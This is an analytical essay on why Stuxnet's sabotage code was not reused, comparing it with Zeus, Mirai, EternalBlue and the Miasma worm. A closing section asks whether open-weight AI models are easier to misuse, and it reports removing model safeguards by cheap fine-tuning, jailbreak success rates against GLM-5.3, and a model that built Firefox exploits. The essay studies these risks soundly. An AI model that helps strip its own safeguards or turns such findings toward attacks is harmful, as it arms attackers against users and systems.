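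Infected computers that could reach the internet reported their names, addresses and basic configuration to control servers, which the makers could also use to modify the campaign. Langner thinks these reports helped the makers identify contractors and the contractors' other clients, and perhaps look for secret nuclear sites. Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked the servers in August 2010, and the worm kept running without instructions. Langner says the makers could never have called off the attack remotely, because the worm had no routine for removing its code from an infected controller.

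Servers are cheap to rent, but it is expensive to employ people to read the reports and rewrite the code. OTbase's *The Stuxnet Story* estimates that development took well over a year before the worm appeared at Natanz in 2007. The makers released new versions until spring 2010, so the operation must have employed specialists for at least four years.

### Slayton's estimate of the cost

Rebecca Slayton, who put Iran's delay at under three months, also estimated what the operation cost each side in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), to test the common belief that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. Scholars still lean towards that belief but have not reached a consensus, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025).

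Slayton argues that costs alone cannot show whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage. She compares the value of an attack to the attacker, minus its cost, with the value of the defence to the defender, minus its cost. The calculation applies to one operation between two particular opponents. A skilled organisation can do the same job with fewer resources, and a complicated aim costs more to achieve than a simple one.

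She starts with a race in which attackers look for flaws to exploit and defenders look for the same flaws to patch. A large system has so many flaws that the defenders will probably miss some, which favours the attackers. But defenders have full access to their own system and can check it continually, and attackers lose much of their advantage when they want a precise physical effect.

Slayton found that skilled labour, rather than technology, made up most of the costs on both sides. The attackers needed both people to find and exploit flaws and nuclear engineers who knew how to disrupt enrichment, while Iran needed administrators to manage and protect its systems. Intelligence was the attackers' main expense, because they could not get the engineers' unwritten knowledge by hacking alone.

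Slayton concluded that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Stuxnet and Iran probably only tens of millions on defence. In Slayton (2017), *Author’s Response to Article Review 83*, she calls these order-of-magnitude estimates and says she did the analysis largely to show how uncertain such figures are. Read loosely, they mean the attackers could have spent anywhere from about two to more than forty times as much as Iran. More research would not necessarily narrow that range, because successful intruders rarely reveal their false starts, which are part of the cost.

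Both sides also seemed to value Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so Slayton doubts that either worried much about the cost of the attack or the defence. A state that wants something badly enough will pay for an inefficient weapon, and she warns operators of power stations and factories not to be complacent just because attacking them is expensive.

Brandon Valeriano, a political scientist who reviewed the article, objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier. Slayton replied that people study the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl because they were important, not because they were typical. Importance is a good reason to study Stuxnet, but it doesn't make the estimate a guide to the cost of other attacks. Slayton's own theory implies that the estimate can't be used that way, since she thinks each operation is complex in its own way.

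Valeriano also hoped that war games could supply better data. In 2015 Slayton had asked an organiser of an NSA defence exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took. He said that the organisers did not count, because recording each attempt would distract the participants, and that the exercises were too artificial to be a good source of data.

Other estimates vary even more. De Volkskrant put the development cost at $1 billion. Costin Raiu, a former head of Kaspersky's research team, doubted this and suggested $20 million, according to a SecurityWeek passage that a reader posted under Cluley's *Stuxnet*. Part of the fiftyfold difference may come from what each figure includes, since writing the malware was only part of the operation. The Bush administration reportedly authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. As an estimate of Stuxnet's cost,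 that figure may be too high, because it could cover other projects, or too low, because it leaves out staff and equipment the intelligence agencies already had.

### Does the cost favour strong states?

The political scientist Jon Lindsay gave the $300 million figure in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). He thought Stuxnet supported the view that turning malware into a weapon that damages machinery is so complex that mainly strong states can do it, so cyberattacks add a little to the power they already have over weaker ones. He was arguing against what he called the Cyber Revolution thesis, which holds that the internet helps weak actors against strong ones, that attack is getting easier and defence harder, and that anonymity undermines deterrence.

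Lucas Kello, an international relations scholar at Oxford, defended the thesis the same year. He argued that defenders must prepare for unpredictable attacks on complicated systems, many of them privately owned. He accepted that attacks could be expensive but thought their cost mattered only relative to the cost of defence. That comparison may suit a long contest between two governments, but it doesn't help much with copycats, because a group with a million dollars cannot mount a hundred-million-dollar attack however much its victim spends on defence.

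Lindsay and Kello argued directly in a 2014 exchange of letters, *A Cyber Disagreement*. Lindsay asked where all the major cyberattacks were if attacking was so easy. He saw little sign that Iran had spent heavily on defence. Iran had relied on default passwords and left publicly known flaws unpatched, and once researchers exposed the worm, the world's security companies gave Iran patches and expertise for free. Yet the attackers spent years on planning and reconnaissance and limited the damage so that nobody would notice, which suggests that they took even these weak defences seriously.

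Kello answered that there had been no nuclear attacks in recent decades either, yet nobody concluded that nuclear weapons were harmless. Fear of retaliation might be holding attackers back. He worried more about non-state actors, because governments might not be able to control a crisis that such groups had started. His example was the wave of attacks on Estonian websites in 2007, which led Estonian officials to consider invoking NATO's collective defence clause.

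Lindsay has the better case on physical sabotage. The attacks on Estonia disrupted websites and services, which takes far less preparation than damaging a machine in a chosen way. Kello's appeal to retaliation is also weakest for the groups that worried him most, because terrorists are harder to deter than governments. In *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, Charles Smythe attributes much of the belief that attack is easy to treating espionage, disruption and lasting damage to systems as one activity. He argues that the skills needed for lasting damage favour the defence.

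But Lindsay's question about missing attacks is less apt now. In 2014 he could say that Stuxnet was the only known cyberattack to have damaged physical infrastructure, but attackers have since cut power and heating in Ukraine. The more capable programs, such as Industroyer and Triton, still seem to have come from well-funded teams, which fits his argument. FrostyGoop, which shut off the heating in Lviv, needed far fewer resources.

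### What expired when the worm became public

The operation also needed secrecy, which its makers lost in 2010. Within weeks, some of what they had bought or stolen became useless to them and to anyone else.

| What Stuxnet relied on | What happened after its discovery | What remained for a copycat |
|---|---|---|
| Windows flaws | Microsoft issued patches, beginning in August 2010 | Computers whose owners had not installed them |
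| Stolen certificates | Verisign revoked both in July 2010 | No way to sign altered drivers |
| The worm's own files | Antivirus companies added signatures, the patterns by which their products recognise known malware | Unprotected computers, or a rewritten worm |
| Control servers | Iran's telecommunications provider blocked access in August 2010 | Nothing, so a copycat would need its own |
| Methods for taking over Siemens controllers | Siemens had patched only one of the related software flaws by late 2013 | Plants with the same Siemens products |

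The antivirus signatures affected copycats more than they had affected Stuxnet's makers, because new malware has no signature. Current antivirus software would have detected the published worm if a copycat had sent it out unchanged. Copycats therefore had to rewrite the parts that spread and hide the worm, find new exploits, or pick victims with old computers.

For years afterwards, antivirus companies' figures for the shortcut flaw showed that plenty of old computers were still in use. Huntley and Shives observe that many users install patches late, and that patching a whole network probably costs more than exploiting one flaw in it. Control-system computers can be especially slow to change, because an update may require a plant to stop production or retest its software.

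Expiry therefore affected criminals and saboteurs differently. A criminal who wants passwords can try an old exploit on a million computers and use whichever ones it opens, but a saboteur targeting one water plant needs the exploit to work on that plant's computers. An old exploit may still work there, since even Natanz had left known flaws open, but otherwise the saboteur has to find or buy a new way in.

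### Could a copycat do it for less?

Langner estimates that hiding the sabotage took well over half of Stuxnet's development cost, which implies that an attacker who doesn't mind discovery could pay much less. In a passage reproduced in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), he explains that most of the money for hiding it went on the overpressure attack, which required the test cascade. Langner thinks such an attacker could even strike again with improved exploits, because other plants may take more than a year to protect themselves.

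How much money this saves depends on whose estimate is right. Slayton's "hundreds of millions" means at least about $200 million, and cutting that by well over half still leaves tens of millions. The same cut to Raiu's $20 million leaves less than $10 million, which a successful criminal gang could afford.

Not hiding the attack would probably save less than Langner suggests, because he counts the test cascade as a cost of concealment. By his own account, even the cruder rotor-speed attack needed testing on centrifuges with gas in them, so an attacker who wanted to break rotors openly would still have had to do some of the same tests to learn how.

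Langner says attackers could also save resources by attacking many similar plants and accepting that some attacks will fail. He gives the example of a power grid, which can easily lose one station but may collapse if several fail at once. But even if one piece of attack code works at every station, the attacker needs a way into each of them and has to stay hidden until the last one is ready. The resources this takes grow with the number of targets, and Langner doesn't estimate them.

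The attackers who struck more than thirty Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025 came close to this plan, but the farms kept producing electricity. In this case, the scale of the attack did not make up for its lack of a precise effect on generation.

There are no public budgets for the attacks in Poland, Lviv or Saudi Arabia to compare with Slayton's estimate, so comparisons have to use the attackers' methods instead. The simple methods used in Lviv and at the Norwegian dam support Langner's claim that others could cause harm without a state's resources.

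Triton's makers had a more difficult goal, but copying Stuxnet would have saved them little work because its Siemens code did not run on the controllers they attacked.

Terrorists can also choose weapons that don't involve computers. According to *Cyberterrorism After STUXNET*, a monograph on whether the worm changed terrorists' motives, means or opportunities, they have ample motive and opportunity but only modest means. It argues that they have not carried out a major cyberattack because the costs outweigh the benefits, and that Stuxnet did not change this. Explosives are cheaper and more predictable, and their damage is immediately visible to the public.

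## Why was other leaked attack code copied within days or weeks?

Attackers often reuse each other's code. Criminals and governments quickly adopted the source code of the Zeus banking malware in 2011 and the Mirai botnet in 2016, and the EternalBlue exploit in 2017. They may have done the same with the Miasma worm, which its operators published in June 2026. Each of these releases resembles Stuxnet in some ways and differs in others, so comparing them can test the explanations for why nobody is known to have reused Stuxnet's payload.

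### Zeus and Mirai

Zeus infected ordinary Windows computers and stole banking passwords by recording what people typed on a bank's website or adding fields to the page that asked for more information. Criminals paid thousands of dollars for it as a kit. In May 2011 the complete source code began circulating on underground forums, and by August other criminals were selling a derivative called Ice IX. A larger derivative, Citadel, followed around the end of the year. When Microsoft and the FBI acted against Citadel in June 2013, Microsoft counted more than 1,400 botnets (networks of infected computers under one controller) and blamed them for over half a billion dollars in losses.

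Three months is slow compared with the other cases, perhaps because the copiers were building a product to sell, not just launching an attack. But Zeus was easy to redirect. It kept its instructions for each bank in a separate configuration file, so a criminal could target a different bank's customers by replacing that file without changing the program. Anyone with an account could look at the bank's web pages, and criminals traded ready-made files. Stuxnet had no such file to swap, and outsiders had no easy way to look inside another plant.

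Mirai took even less work to reuse. It searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and routers, tried about sixty factory-set names and passwords, and used the devices it captured to flood websites with traffic. In September 2016 its operators used it to attack Krebs on Security, the journalist Brian Krebs's site. On 30 September Paras Jha, an American student who later pleaded guilty, posted the source code on a hacking forum under the name Anna-senpai. Prosecutors said he wanted plausible deniability if the police found the code on his computers, since other people would have it too.

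Attackers soon reused Mirai's code after its release. Level 3, an American internet carrier, counted 213,000 infected devices before the release and 493,000 by the middle of October. On 21 October, three weeks after the release, attackers used a Mirai variant against Dyn, a company whose servers help browsers find websites, and many Americans could not reach Twitter or Netflix for much of the day. In late November the operator of another variant accidentally cut off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers by crashing routers he was trying to infect. That kind of mistake would ruin an attempt to sabotage a single plant, but an attacker with hundreds of thousands of devices can tolerate it.

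### EternalBlue

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files, and it let an attacker take over a machine across a network without the owner doing anything. Security researchers generally believe that the US National Security Agency wrote it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it with other tools on 14 April 2017, a month after Microsoft had patched the flaw.

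Within about a week, researchers scanning the internet found tens of thousands of computers carrying a back door from the same release. Criminals then used EternalBlue to install cryptocurrency-mining software. On 12 May, 28 days after the leak, WannaCry used it to spread from computer to computer, encrypting files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. NotPetya, which began in Ukraine on 27 June, combined EternalBlue with other ways of spreading. The White House later estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

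The attackers reused the exploit with their own payloads, as criminals had done in 2010 with the shortcut flaw that Stuxnet exploited. A payload that encrypts files works on nearly any computer, so they didn't have to learn anything about their victims.

EternalBlue weakens three explanations for why few attackers reused Stuxnet's code. It probably came from a government, so a sophisticated origin does not stop strangers from using a tool. The Shadow Brokers released it as a finished program, so attackers did not need its source code. Attackers used it even though a patch already existed, so a patch does much less to prevent reuse when there are millions of possible victims and many are slow to update.

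The same release also contained exploits for Lotus Domino, an IBM mail server. They apparently had the same makers as EternalBlue, but no comparable outbreak followed. The obvious reason is that far fewer organisations ran Lotus Domino than used Windows file sharing, although the exploits also differed in technical ways that affect how easily a worm can use them.

### Miasma, which began as a copy

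Miasma descends from a worm called Shai-Hulud, which steals passwords and access keys from programmers' computers. Shai-Hulud spreads mainly through npm, the public registry where JavaScript programmers get shared code. It uses stolen keys to publish infected versions of the victim's packages, which then infect the computers of people who install them. A criminal group called TeamPCP launched a wave of these attacks on 11 May 2026. Akamai (2026) found that new repositories hosting the worm's source code appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing site, the next day.

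TeamPCP presented its release of the Shai-Hulud worm as part of a competition in supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, and invited other attackers to modify and run the code (Phoenix Security, 2026). The first clone came to light on 17 May, five days after the release. According to SecurityWeek's *First Shai-Hulud Worm Clones Emerge*, one attacker had published four malicious packages, including a direct clone of the worm that used the attacker's own server and key. The security company OX Security found that the attacker had barely changed the code (Paganini, 2026). Unit 42 (2026), the research team of Palo Alto Networks, also concluded that the release had already led to separate copycat activity.

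The people behind the Miasma worm were far more ambitious. Pluto Security's *The cast* (2026) treats them as a separate group that built on TeamPCP's released code. Their first wave came on 1 June, 20 days after the release. Microsoft (2026) found 32 infected packages, in more than 90 versions, published under the name of the software company Red Hat. The attackers had got into Red Hat's publishing process, so the packages carried authentic signatures. They infected another 57 packages within days. Constantin's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (2026) reports that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories on 5 June, after the worm had used previously stolen credentials to plant malware there.

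On 8 June the group published its own source code with the message, "In the spirit of TeamPCP open-sourcing Shai-Hulud, we're giving back too." Dataminr (2026), which dates the release to 9 June, noted that it was the second such release in 28 days.

It is less certain that anyone outside the group has used Miasma itself. A new wave of attacks began on 24 June, 16 days after the release. OX Security's *Alright Lets See If This Works* (2026) counted 23 affected packages, with 52,640 combined monthly downloads, and 338 repositories of stolen credentials. Sonatype's *Miasma Returns* (2026) found that three of those packages seemed clean but identified three other infected ones. OX Security thought a new attacker was probably responsible, because the encryption keys were new. But keys are easy to change, and OX Security also linked these to a variant called Hades, which Pluto Security dates to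 6 and 7 June, before the release, and attributes to Miasma's own operators. Phoenix Security's *Miasma/Hades Variant Hits LeoPlatform* calls the attribution unsettled, which seems right. The well-documented cases of reuse by outsiders therefore involve Miasma's parent, which they first reused after five days and then on a large scale after 20.

Running the worm had become easy, but repeating what Miasma's operators did to Red Hat still took some skill and a good set of stolen credentials. The French technology site Clubic went further, claiming that repeating the attack no longer took expertise, only the ability to copy a repository (*Le code source d'une des pires cyberattaques de 2026* (2026)). SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* does describe a package with documentation and tests, whose operators need no control servers of their own, only stolen GitHub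 access tokens. But the documentation also listed several functions as untested or broken, and the code does not supply access to a popular package. The clone's author in May published under misspelled and invented names, and all four packages together had about 2,600 downloads a week.

### Stuxnet beside the other four

The skill entries in this table are rough judgements. The last row covers only Stuxnet's payload, because the entries for its Windows exploits would be much like those for EternalBlue.

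| Released code | Breadth of targets | Changes needed before use | Skill needed | Equipment needed | Payoff to a criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | Customers of almost any online bank | A new configuration file | Low to run, moderate to improve | Ordinary computers and a rented server | Money from bank accounts |
| Mirai | Hundreds of thousands of devices with factory passwords | New server addresses | Low | Rented servers | Fees for attacks on request |
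| EternalBlue | Unpatched Windows computers everywhere | A payload to put behind it | Moderate | Ordinary computers | Ransoms or mined cryptocurrency |
| Miasma | Programmers who publish shared code | New keys | Low to run, higher to reach popular packages | An ordinary computer and stolen access tokens | Credentials to use or sell |
| Stuxnet's payload | One enrichment plant | A new target description and a new physical attack | High, in both software and process engineering | Matching controllers and, for precise damage, a test bed | None without a further scheme for extortion |

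People who copied the other four could also test their work at almost no cost. If a Mirai variant failed to infect any cameras, its operator found out within hours and could change it. Someone adapting Stuxnet's payload to a chemical plant would have to test it on a built or borrowed part of a plant, or learn from a failed attack that might alert the victim.

Stuxnet also used to differ from the other leaked code in having no readable source code, but the reconstruction Amir wrote about has been public since September 2026. That is about as long as Ice IX took to follow Zeus, and no known attack has used the reconstruction.

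### Who would have wanted a copy?

Perhaps other attackers could have adapted Stuxnet but had little reason to. This explanation works better for some groups than for others.

Criminals have the strongest reason to attack ordinary computers instead of industrial equipment. In May 2021 the ransomware gang DarkSide broke into Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US east coast. The gang encrypted business computers and did not touch the equipment that ran the pipeline, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. An attacker could therefore get money from an industrial company without understanding its machinery. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that ransomware victims paid more than $1 billion in 2023 and roughly $800 million in 2024.

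Sabotage is also badly suited to extortion. Companies pay ransoms largely because they expect to get their files back, but an attacker can't undo physical damage to a turbine. A criminal could threaten damage in advance, but making the threat credible would probably mean revealing the intrusion, which would give engineers a chance to disconnect the equipment. In a survey of 200 executives in the electricity, oil, gas and water industries, a quarter said they had faced extortion attempts in 2010. The published figures do not show whether any of these involved control systems.

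Criminals also worry about attracting government attention. Within days of the Colonial attack, DarkSide announced that it was closing, and the US Justice Department later recovered most of the bitcoin. According to Pluto Security, TeamPCP's leader told an interviewer that the group does not target hospitals or governments, and that some members "do not want the smoke from law enforcement". He is a criminal describing his own group, but the caution makes sense for anyone who wants to stay in business.

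People with a grudge have attacked control systems, but they had easier ways to do it. In 2000 Vitek Boden, who had worked for the contractor that installed a sewerage control system in Queensland, Australia, spent months making its pumps malfunction, which released raw sewage that killed marine life. He used equipment and software he had taken from the contractor. An insider like him already has most of what Stuxnet's makers spent years collecting. Boden could also watch what happened and try again, whereas Stuxnet's makers had to write nearly all of their instructions in advance.

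Pranksters mostly want amusement or a reputation. Zone-h, a website that records defaced web pages, logged about 1.4 million defacements in 2010, and the hackers gave "just for fun" as the reason for more than half. A few pranks have had physical effects. In 2008, two years before Stuxnet became public, a 14-year-old in Poland built an infrared device that let him switch tram tracks in his own city, where he could see the result. He derailed four trams and injured several people.

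Few activists seem to want this kind of damage. In a survey of 353 students at a university in the American Midwest, about 3 percent thought it would be appropriate to attack a foreign country's regional power grid if that country had harmed their own, while more than a fifth would have accepted defacing a foreign website. Approving of an attack is very different from carrying one out, but 3 percent of a large population is still many people, so a lack of willing activists cannot be the whole explanation. The hackers who opened the Norwegian dam's valve in 2025, whom Norway's security service linked to Russia, were willing to attack and needed only a weak password to get in.

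Terrorists plainly have the motive, and *Cyberterrorism After STUXNET* had already attributed their restraint to limited resources and high costs. They would also have to accept failure. Their bombs often fail, and a group's first attempt to damage a control system would probably fail too, unless it had a laboratory to practise in.

Lack of motive is a weaker explanation for governments than for any other group. Around twenty to thirty militaries had respectable cyberwarfare abilities by the time Stuxnet appeared, according to intelligence officials, and many of them had enemies. Lucas Kello suggested that fear of retaliation might hold attackers back, but it did not stop governments from using leaked code in WannaCry, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, or in NotPetya, which they blamed on Russia's military intelligence service. Both attacks looked like ordinary ransomware,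 so North Korea and Russia may have expected to avoid blame. Russia's attacks on the electricity grid were in Ukraine, where it was already fighting and had less to fear from one more provocation. Fear of retaliation may therefore affect which targets governments choose more than which code they use.

Iran had copies of Stuxnet, engineers who knew the equipment and a reason for revenge. In April 2012 somebody erased data from computers at Iran's oil ministry and national oil company. In August malware called Shamoon erased data on some 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. US officials blamed Iran, and a leaked National Security Agency memo from 2013 described Iran's ability to learn from attacks on it. If the officials were right, Iran imitated the April attack within four months, but in sixteen years it has not been publicly caught imitating Stuxnet, which was more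 complicated. Erasing data was an easier way to retaliate.

### When do attackers reuse code?

These cases suggest a simple rule. Attackers reuse code when the expected gain exceeds the cost of adapting and deploying it, and when it beats the next easiest method. Let G be what a successful attack is worth to the attacker, p the chance of success, A the cost of adapting the code and D the cost of deploying it. Reuse then requires that

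p × G − A − D > 0

and that the left-hand side is also larger than the net gain from the best alternative.

A gang seeking money has reason to copy Stuxnet's code only if it expects to make more that way than with other attacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gang wants to extort money from a water company. Ordinary ransomware costs $20,000 and has a 10 percent chance of bringing in $1 million, so the expected profit is $80,000. Threatening the pumps might double the chance of payment and triple the ransom, which would raise the expected payment to $600,000. If adapting and deploying Stuxnet's code costs $1 million, the gang can expect to lose money. If the cost falls to $550,000, the expected profit is $50,000, which is still less than the gang would make with ransomware. The cost of copying could therefore fall by almost half without giving the gang a reason to copy the code.

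For Mirai and Zeus, A was close to zero and the copiers had few easier ways to earn as much. For EternalBlue, D was also tiny, because the worm found its own victims. WannaCry's operators collected only about $140,000 in bitcoin, less than a dollar per infected computer, which would have been a poor return if each victim had taken any effort. Stuxnet's shortcut exploit passed the same test in 2010, but its payload failed because A was large and most attackers had something easier to do.

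The rule can't predict what attackers will do unless somebody estimates the numbers first, because after the event anyone can say that an attacker who did nothing must have expected too little gain. G also includes reputation, revenge and enjoyment, and nobody can put a figure on them. The public face of xploitrs, a group that worked with TeamPCP, says he has made no money from the attacks, and Miasma's operators gave their toolkit away. The rule is most useful for comparing two uses of the same code by the same kind of attacker, or for working out what would change if one of the costs fell.

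### Which explanations can the cases separate?

Attackers reused EternalBlue despite a government's involvement, missing source code and published patches, so none of these can be enough by itself to explain why nobody copied Stuxnet's payload. Comparing Stuxnet with other leaked code is much less useful for choosing among the remaining explanations, because Zeus, Mirai, EternalBlue and Miasma all had many targets, needed few changes, ran on ordinary equipment and offered criminals a quick return. Stuxnet's payload differed in all four ways, and any one of these differences would explain the outcome equally well.

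Separating them requires a case that breaks the pattern, such as industrial attack code that is easy to run against many targets. Something close to this existed soon after Stuxnet. In March 2011 a Moscow company, Gleg, began selling a package of 22 exploits for industrial software, and six days later the researcher Luigi Auriemma published demonstration code for 34 flaws. In January 2012 other researchers described flaws in PLCs from five manufacturers and added exploits for some of those flaws to Metasploit. Éireann Leverett had found about 7,500 control-system devices connected to the internet.

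No known wave of sabotage followed. Attackers had reachable targets and code that needed little skill, so they probably lacked a motive. This is the best evidence that motive mattered independently of difficulty, but it is not conclusive. Someone can use an exploit to crash or take over a controller without knowing how to cause worthwhile damage. Attacks that crashed controllers might also have gone unnoticed if plant staff blamed a fault.

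NotPetya's operators gave victims no working way to recover their files and seem to have wanted destruction, so attack code can be reused without a payoff to criminals if a government has its own purpose for it. But NotPetya's leaked code didn't need a test bed, so the case doesn't show that a government would have reused code that did.

Zeus, Mirai and EternalBlue are famous largely because so many people copied them, and leaked code that everyone ignored seldom makes the news. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often leaks lead to copying, or to show that Stuxnet is the one exception. A fairer test would start with a complete list of leaked tools, chosen without regard to what happened after the leak, and count how many of those tools attackers used. The Shadow Brokers' release is a small version of such a list, and most of the tools in it never became famous.

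## Are released model weights usable in a way Stuxnet's code was not?

Stuxnet, Zeus, Mirai and EternalBlue all began as attack tools. Developers usually build open-weight models, AI models whose weights anyone may download and run, for writing, programming and answering questions, but the same weights can also help someone look for flaws in a web browser. People who worry about open weights argue that this range of uses makes them much easier to misuse than Stuxnet's payload was. The argument is strong for attacks on ordinary software and much weaker for attacks that have to physically damage a machine.

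### What a downloader gets

A download consists of very large files of weights, which are the numbers set during training, along with a short description of how they fit together. Free software loads the files and produces a working model.

Most developers don't release their training data, so outsiders can fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples) but cannot rebuild it from scratch or change its basic design (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, *Open-Access AI*, 2024). The paper compares the weights to a finished cake, because nobody can take one apart and be sure of every ingredient and how the baker combined them. Outsiders who had Stuxnet's binary were in a similar position.

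Released model weights are easier to adapt to a new purpose than Stuxnet's code was. An attacker who wanted to use Stuxnet against a water plant would have had to understand the code and rewrite much of it. Someone who wants a model to do a different task can type a different request without understanding the weights.

Licences may forbid some uses, but developers struggle to enforce them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly put to Chinese military use although the licence prohibited it. Some licences hardly restrict users. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative of its main model, under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

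### What it takes to run one

A computer has to hold the weights in memory while the model runs. Developers often train with 16 bits for each weight, but users can round them to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes of memory, while an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32.

Large models therefore run on data-centre chips. The table assumes chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, like Nvidia's widely used H100. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the size of the main GLM-5.3 model, and the investor Tunguz gives the size of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

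| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits each | Chips needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 160 GB | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 700 billion | 350 GB | 5 |
| A model with a trillion weights | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

These are minimum figures, because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Unlike cascades of centrifuges, such chips can be rented, usually in servers of eight. Assuming each chip costs $3 an hour, the server for the trillion-weight model costs $24 an hour, or $576 a day. A criminal gang could easily afford that, though a teenager probably could not for long.

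Users can also pay a hosting company to run an open model for them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute compared the cost of a simulated attack that used 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed models from the US company Anthropic), an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. But hosting companies can keep records and close accounts, so an attacker who wants privacy has to pay for hardware.

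Running a model of a given ability also takes less and less hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best AI models from a year or less earlier (*Open-weight models*).

### The argument that weights are different

The argument that released weights are more usable than Stuxnet's code starts with their generality. Stuxnet's payload was useful only at Natanz, whereas a capable model can work on any software its user gives it. AISI tested open models on 70 short tasks that included finding flaws, analysing binaries, breaking into websites and cryptography, and Z.ai built its model for everyday programming. Models are plainly more general than Stuxnet's payload, but a general model can still be bad at a particular harmful task.

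Weights also work as delivered. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested, and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly. Someone who ran Stuxnet's payload without the right controllers saw almost nothing happen.

Adapting a released model by fine-tuning also costs far less than training a new one, and users can remove the refusals that developers build in. In 2023 researchers stripped the safeguards from one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 without making it noticeably less capable. Newer open models also have weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's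 developer, Z.ai, so the comparison deserves some caution. Testers without that conflict of interest also met little resistance from recent open models.

Finally, nobody can patch or recall released weights, whereas patches and revoked certificates stopped parts of Stuxnet from working. A closed model, which users reach only through its developer's service, also has weaknesses, but the developer can fix them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those companies can update the model, limit what a customer does or close the account. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that such controls stop working once people run the model on their own machines.

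Together these premises suggest that weights take almost no effort to adapt, whereas Stuxnet's payload took a great deal. They don't show that a model supplies whatever a particular attacker was missing. Langner's remark that a cyber weapon is "just bits and bytes" applies to weights as well as to Stuxnet, but copying Stuxnet was not enough to attack another plant. Easy copying therefore proves little on its own, and the argument about weights has to rest on how general they are and how easily they can be adapted.

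### What the weights leave to the attacker

Critics of the argument reply that a model needs a lot of supporting software. Nobel and colleagues note that even a chatbot requires a system engineered around the model. For hacking, somebody has to build and test software that lets the model run commands, see the results and try again.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry of Epoch AI measured how much this costs. They chose the Firefox browser because its maker, Mozilla, publishes the code of security fixes before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study a fix to learn about the flaw and exploit it in the meantime. They gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours per attempt, and it built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. The attacks worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026.

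Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the team spent more than $100,000 on the whole project, much of it on preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the target. Across the six versions, that is at least $17,000 each. Someone who already had the set-up would pay only about $1,000 for each new version, so the average would fall as more were made. The team also spent around $100,000 attacking Google's Chrome browser and failed, but it did not consider this strong evidence that a better method or model would fail.

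GLM-5.3 depended on being able to test its work. It diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added further stages when Firefox's protections blocked its attack. Anyone can test browser attacks by installing Firefox and attacking their own copy, but Stuxnet's makers needed a test bed that was harder to get.

The Firefox attacks also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder, but anyone with the weights can still use the model to look for another flaw. Stuxnet's code, by contrast, lost some of its usefulness to copiers when Microsoft patched Windows in 2010.

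An attacker with a working exploit also has to reach a target. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and largely supports them, uses the Firefox experiment in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) to argue that finding an exploit is one step among several, because the attacker must still get people to visit the malicious page. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* also lists finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection as work that takes time and money, but adds that writing the exploit has historically been the step most limited by scarce expertise. If so, a model that writes exploits well removes more of the difficulty than a simple count of steps suggests. An attacker who wants to cause physical harm also needs equipment, which can't be downloaded.

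### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can download the same weights. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that open-source software developers and small security teams should have their own advanced tools instead of depending on a few closed-model companies. Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, Papadatos called this claim overstated.

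Delangue's argument fits companies that run their own services and can fix them within hours. It fits badly where computer owners are slow to install updates, because finding a flaw sooner doesn't help a machine that never gets the fix. Stuxnet's shortcut exploit stayed useful for years because of such unpatched computers. In the Firefox experiment, the attacker learned about the flaw from the published fix.

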